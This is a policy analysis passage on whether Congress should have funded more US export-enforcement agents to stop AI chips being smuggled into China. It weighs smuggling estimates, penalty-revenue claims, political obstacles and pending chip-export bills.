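Nobody knows how many AI chips are smuggled into China, and published estimates vary widely. In a June 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a median of 140,000. They had to rely on press reports and other indirect evidence. Smuggling would be a major source of computing power for Chinese AI companies at the high end of that range, but would amount to a few large deals at the low end.

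In July 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the Trump administration tightened controls. It based this on sales contracts, company filings and people with knowledge of the deals. A letter from the Senate Banking Committee cites the report alongside a statement Nvidia's Jensen Huang made two months before it, that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted to China.

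Prosecutions since then make that statement hard to defend. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced action against a network that it said was smuggling Nvidia's H200 chips, according to a second letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2025). Peters also cited indictments and arrests in Texas and Florida over illegal exports of AI chips. Court cases cover only the schemes that investigators found.

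In the alleged diversion of servers through Southeast Asia, the front company bought $2.5 billion worth of servers, about 14 times what Export Enforcement spent on all its work in FY2024 and FY2025. Prosecutors do not say that every server went to China, but if even half did, this scheme alone would exceed the *Financial Times* estimate.

When smuggling happens on that scale, a few agents who stop one large buyer could achieve more than dozens who spread their time over small shipments, so BIS's choice of cases matters a great deal. Agents also need time to pursue a difficult case, and they have less of it with 22 others open.

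The case offers less support for hiring more inspectors. The Commerce Department arranged an inspection, and the defendants allegedly had relabelled copies of the servers ready for it. A second officer would have seen the same copies. An unannounced visit, or an officer with the time and training to switch the machines on, would have had a better chance of exposing them. BIS agents eventually helped obtain the indictment, but the servers were long gone by then.

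None of these estimates can show how much smuggling an extra 100 agents would prevent. That depends on how many schemes the agents would find, how quickly they could act, and whether smugglers would move to other routes.

### Obstacles that more staff would not remove

Foreign governments can limit inspections no matter how many officers BIS has. China's commerce ministry must agree to each end-use check there, and for years it scheduled few. In October 2022, BIS announced that it would propose a company for the Unverified List if a government had not scheduled a check within 60 days, and for the Entity List after 120 days. The new policy needed very few extra people and led China to schedule many more checks. BIS completed 116 checks on 99 Chinese parties in FY2023.

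Political decisions can limit what enforcement staff achieve. Warren wrote in her letter that BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since 9 October 2025, and cited reports that it had refused to add more than 100 companies that officials considered security risks. If senior officials decline to list a front company that an analyst has identified, exporters may go on supplying it.

In late 2026, insiders accused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his deputies of impeding investigations into Nvidia chip smuggling, according to CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*. One source said that cases "died inside Commerce" and that the department's investigators turned to the FBI.

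One disputed investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that BIS began examining in 2024 on suspicion of sending Nvidia chips to China. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) summarises reporting by *The New York Times*. Unnamed officials told the newspaper that Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the investigators in August 2025, citing Kessler's permission, and that the Justice Department later asked for and received the case. The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book", and prosecutors have filed no public charges.

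If the insiders are right, a larger staff would have brought more cases to the same officials, who could have blocked those as well.

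## Should Congress have provided more?

Congress had good reason to give Export Enforcement more than it did for FY2026, though not to accept every number BIS put forward. The unit's agents were overstretched, and the $68 million Congress left out was small compared with the $2.5 billion of servers in a single alleged smuggling scheme. The administration's boldest argument, that new agents would pay for themselves in fines, is much weaker. It depends on a few very large cases, and none of the ones BIS officials name involved AI chips. Some of the worst gaps in the controls also came from policy decisions, which a larger budget would not have changed.

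### Who asked for more, and what for

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024), an AI policy advocacy group, asked House appropriators in June 2024 to grant the full increase BIS had requested for FY2025, which it put at $31.4 million (the request was for $32.4 million). It wanted a larger BIS presence abroad, especially in Taiwan; cloud software to replace decades-old systems; and analysis of AI to support limits on foreigners renting American computing power online. Its letter relied on work by two think tanks, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) on outdated enforcement technology and the Center for a New American Security on chip smuggling.

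Some of the group's evidence is weak. The group wrote that BIS's inflation-adjusted funding had been flat since 2010 and that the bureau was issuing twice as many licences as in 2012. GAO's figures, which start in FY2013, show inflation-adjusted funding and licence applications each growing by about half.

A year later the FY2026 request won support from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that usually favours spending cuts. Dorsey (2025), in *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge*, noted that a single export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia, and that BIS still relied on computer systems built in 2006 and 2008. The requested increase was $112 million, not the $122 million in the title, which appears in the request as the part of the budget that BIS could spend with no deadline.

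Dorsey also called the bureau's return on investment "staggering" because in FY2023 it processed licence applications worth more than 1,000 times its budget. That figure is the value of the goods exporters wanted to ship, and it doesn't measure how much harm BIS prevented. The point about old computers is better, but the request would have done little about them, because BIS described the increase in terms of agents, overseas officers and engineers and named no new system.

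For FY2027, Kessler asked for engineers as well as agents. The request included $11.7 million for 38 technical staff, whose assessments form the basis for enforcement cases. That is one for every seven or eight new agents, compared with one for every five in the FY2026 request. Another $20 million was for tariff investigations. In a letter to Congress, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) still urged approval of the full $215 million increase, which it wanted for enforcement officers and modern computer systems. It was the only signatory, as it had been for its 2024 letter.

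Members of both parties supported a larger budget in principle, but sometimes only a slightly larger one. In July 2025, Senator Chris Van Hollen, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that drafts the Senate's CJS bill, called the planned increase "a healthy amount, believe me", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Panel Backs BIS Whistleblower Program, Eyes BIS Budget Increase*, though he couldn't recall the figure. The bill's increase was $20 million, less than a fifth of the increase the administration wanted.

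### Would new agents pay for themselves?

Commerce Secretary Lutnick told House appropriators in April 2026 that export enforcement agents would pay for themselves. He said agents stop companies from breaking the rules and then fine them, and "make way, way more revenue for the United States of America", according to Roll Call. He wanted nearly $152 million for 290 agents and their support staff, so each agent would have to bring in about $524,000 a year to cover the cost.

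The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in its FY2026 request that each agent had generated an average of more than $3.3 million a year in penalties since 2012. By that measure, additional agents would easily pay for themselves. But the same page lists only about $11.5 million for the latest full year, made up of $6.5 million in civil penalties and nearly $5 million in criminal fines. That is about $77,000 for each of the roughly 150 investigators, or just under $200,000 if forfeited property and restitution, which compensates victims, are included.

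Kessler reported that penalties then rose from $16 million in 2024 (possibly the calendar year) to $324 million in 2025. The table applies each year's results per agent to 290 new agents, assuming that about 150 agents produced the FY2024 and 2025 totals.

| Basis | Penalties per agent per year | Implied total from 290 agents |
|---|---|---|
| BIS average since 2012 | $3.3 million | $957 million |
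| FY2024 | $77,000 | $22 million |
| 2025 | $2.2 million | $626 million |

So the new agents might bring in six times their cost or a seventh of it, depending on the years chosen. The range is wide because a few cases dominate the totals. The Chinese telecoms company ZTE accounted for $1.19 billion and Seagate for $300 million. BIS did not publish the calculation behind its $3.3 million average. If it employed 100 agents over 12 years, the average implies penalties of about $4 billion, and those two cases would make up more than a third. The remainder may include fines from cases that other agencies led.

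The 2025 rise in penalties is also poor evidence for hiring more agents. Penalties went up about twentyfold although BIS had no more money than the year before, so extra agents cannot explain the rise. Policy probably explains at least part of it. Lutnick announced plans for much larger fines in March 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Expect 'Dramatic Increase' in Export Penalties, Commerce Secretary Says* (2025). The timing of settlements also matters, because cases take years to close.

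Kessler named three large settlements from the year to July 2026:

- Applied Materials: $252 million, over illegal shipments of chip-making equipment through another country
- Cadence Design Systems: $95 million, over illegal exports of chip-design software
- Bosch: $36 million, over microelectronics and car software that reached a company on the Entity List

The first two concern China's ability to make its own chips, which matters for AI, but none of the three involved smuggled AI chips. Smuggling cases may yield much less, because a front company can close and its organisers may be abroad. Established companies have strong reasons to settle, since they have assets in the United States and want to keep exporting. BIS can impose a civil penalty of up to twice the value of a transaction, according to its *Penalties*, so $2.5 billion of illegal sales could in theory bring a $5 billion penalty,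 but BIS would have to find someone able to pay it.

BIS argued that with many more agents, large penalties would become more frequent. That is plausible, because overworked agents set aside difficult cases. But the number of big companies with serious violations is limited, and the 290th agent is unlikely to find another case as large as Applied Materials. If higher fines deter companies, revenue should eventually fall, which would count as failure by Lutnick's test even though the controls were working. Judging agents by the fines they bring in could also draw them towards wealthy companies with poor paperwork and away from smugglers.

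BIS does not keep the money from penalties and fines. Civil penalties normally go to the Treasury's general fund and criminal fines to the Crime Victims Fund, as the Congressional Budget Office explained for a consumer-protection bill in *Seventeen pieces of commerce and consumer regulatory legislation* (2025). A large settlement may therefore reduce the federal deficit, but Congress still has to appropriate money for the salaries of the agents who won it. The better argument for hiring agents is that they might stop chips from reaching China, whether or not anyone pays a fine.

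### Objections to a larger budget

BIS could not show GAO how it had arrived at its staffing numbers, which gives good reason to doubt that Export Enforcement needed exactly 226 more positions in FY2026 but little reason to think it needed only 52. Congress could have provided more money in stages and made the later stages conditional on the workforce plan that GAO recommended. The request would have let BIS carry over unspent money from the $122 million indefinitely, which made slow hiring less of an obstacle.

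A harder objection is that the government was loosening the controls while asking for money to enforce them. The January 2026 rule allowed BIS to approve sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case. Lutnick said in April that none had yet been sold. By Kessler's budget hearing on 14 July, BIS had approved licences worth roughly $10 billion but very few chips had shipped, according to Legis1. Money spent on stopping H200 smuggling does less for security if China can buy the same chips legally.

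But smugglers also deal in chips that China cannot legally buy. Nvidia's Blackwell chips are a generation ahead of the H200, and smugglers have a strong motive to supply them as long as the United States blocks their sale. The bureau must also police licensed sales. More agents would not, however, resolve two lawmakers' complaints. At the hearing, Republican Bill Huizenga challenged Kessler over the bureau's 31 May guidance, which appeared to let Chinese companies keep Blackwell chips they had obtained through smuggling or loopholes. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to using export controls as leverage in trade talks.

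Senator Warren gave a detailed example of a gap that BIS itself had created. Huawei had used an intermediary to order what may have been millions of advanced chips from TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, which manufactures chips that other companies design. In January 2025 BIS responded with a rule telling foundries to presume that advanced chips needed an export licence unless the foundries had carried out certain checks. The presumption had an effect only where BIS required a licence, and for many countries that requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule. When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, foundries could again supply unvetted intermediaries outside China.

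Warren raised this with Kessler in a letter of 23 July 2026 and said BIS had had "every opportunity to fix this loophole", according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). Representative Young Kim (2026), a Republican, had also raised the concern nine days earlier, asking Kessler about Chinese companies obtaining American-designed AI chips through foundry subsidiaries abroad.

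In November, BIS issued a remote-access rule that also restored earlier licence requirements and left foundries fewer ways to overcome the presumption, as Morrison Foerster explained. The rule answers much of Warren's complaint about the gap but supports the larger point behind it. BIS made the change 18 months after abandoning the AI Diffusion Rule and before Congress had passed an FY2027 budget, so a lack of money does not explain the delay.

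For lawful exporters, the danger is that a bureau with more investigators and little guidance will catch companies that misunderstood a rule BIS has rewritten several times. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (September 2026) reports that penalties have risen while government training and outreach have slowed. *Mind the Gap* (Powers 2026), also from CSIS, offers four steps to keep compliance manageable.

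More staff could make this better or worse. BIS wrote in its FY2026 request that agents would educate companies as well as investigate them, and it reported more than 3,000 outreach, liaison and preventive activities in the previous fiscal year. Outreach also helps investigators, who depend on sellers to report suspicious orders. Congress could have met the objection and still funded the agents by reserving part of the increase for outreach.

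Representative Kamlager-Dove supported the FY2026 increase but warned in June 2025 that the United States could not rely on slowing China down. The same budget would have cut the National Science Foundation's chip research by 54 per cent and its funding for bringing new chip designs to market by 28 per cent, according to Axios. Her point is a sound criticism of the budget as a whole but a weak reason to refuse BIS the money, because the bureau's increase was far too small to require cuts on that scale, and Congress could reject those cuts separately.

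Some companies and experts go further and argue that the controls do harm by closing a huge market to American firms and encouraging Chinese companies to develop their own chips. If they are right, Congress should change the rules rather than enforce them badly, which lets smugglers keep supplying chips that honest exporters can't sell.

### What could help besides more staff

Congress is considering several measures that would cost less than hundreds of new agents. Most would work better if BIS also had more people.

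The *Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would pay whistleblowers who report violations between 10 and 30 per cent of the resulting fine. For a $300 million fine like Seagate's, the reward would be $30 million to $90 million. Foreigners could also claim rewards, which matters because much of the smuggling happens abroad. For example, a warehouse worker in Southeast Asia who saw someone moving labels onto fake servers could have a strong reason to report it.

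The Senate text, reproduced by congress.wiki (2026), would also put fines from whistleblower cases into a new fund, which would pay the rewards and the costs of the programme. BIS could spend what was left on other enforcement, but at the end of each year any money not needed for outstanding rewards would go to the Treasury. This is the nearest Congress has come to Lutnick's idea of agents who pay for themselves, although BIS would have to cover the start-up costs from its existing budget.

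The scheme has two weaknesses. The reward is a share of the fine BIS collects, so a tip that sent a smuggler to prison would earn nothing if the smuggler could not pay a fine. BIS would also have to judge within 60 days whether each report was credible and open an investigation if it was, adding to the leads its agents already struggle to follow up. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026, according to Senator Mike Rounds' *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*. FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* records that a House committee had approved a companion bill by 43 votes to 1 on 22 April. Neither bill has become law.

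The Chip Security Act would make BIS require safeguards against chip diversion, which could include location trackers, on-site audits or legal statements from buyers. CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates the cost at $12 million from 2026 to 2031, enough for ten more employees. By comparison, BIS wanted $106 million for Export Enforcement in FY2026 alone.

The bill's effect would depend on which safeguards BIS chose. A signal from the chip could reveal that a server had left Malaysia for China, even if an inspector found a convincing copy in its place. A signed statement from the buyer would be much easier to fake. Trackers would also produce alerts for agents to investigate, often in countries where BIS has no officer. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, and in November it was among at least four chip-export bills that lawmakers were promoting,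 according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

**Higher fines** would need few extra staff, and CSIS noted in September that pending legislation could raise them. The maximum civil penalty is now $374,474 per violation or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater, and the second limit is already severe for large chip deals. Criminal fines can reach $1 million per violation. The chance of getting caught probably matters more to a smuggler than the size of the fine, and that chance depends largely on agents.

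The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, so the administration could not license them during that time. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed on 3 December 2026 to attach the act and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill. House and Senate leaders had already accepted the plan, but Congress had not yet passed the defence bill. Even with the ban, BIS agents would still have to catch anyone who smuggled the chips.
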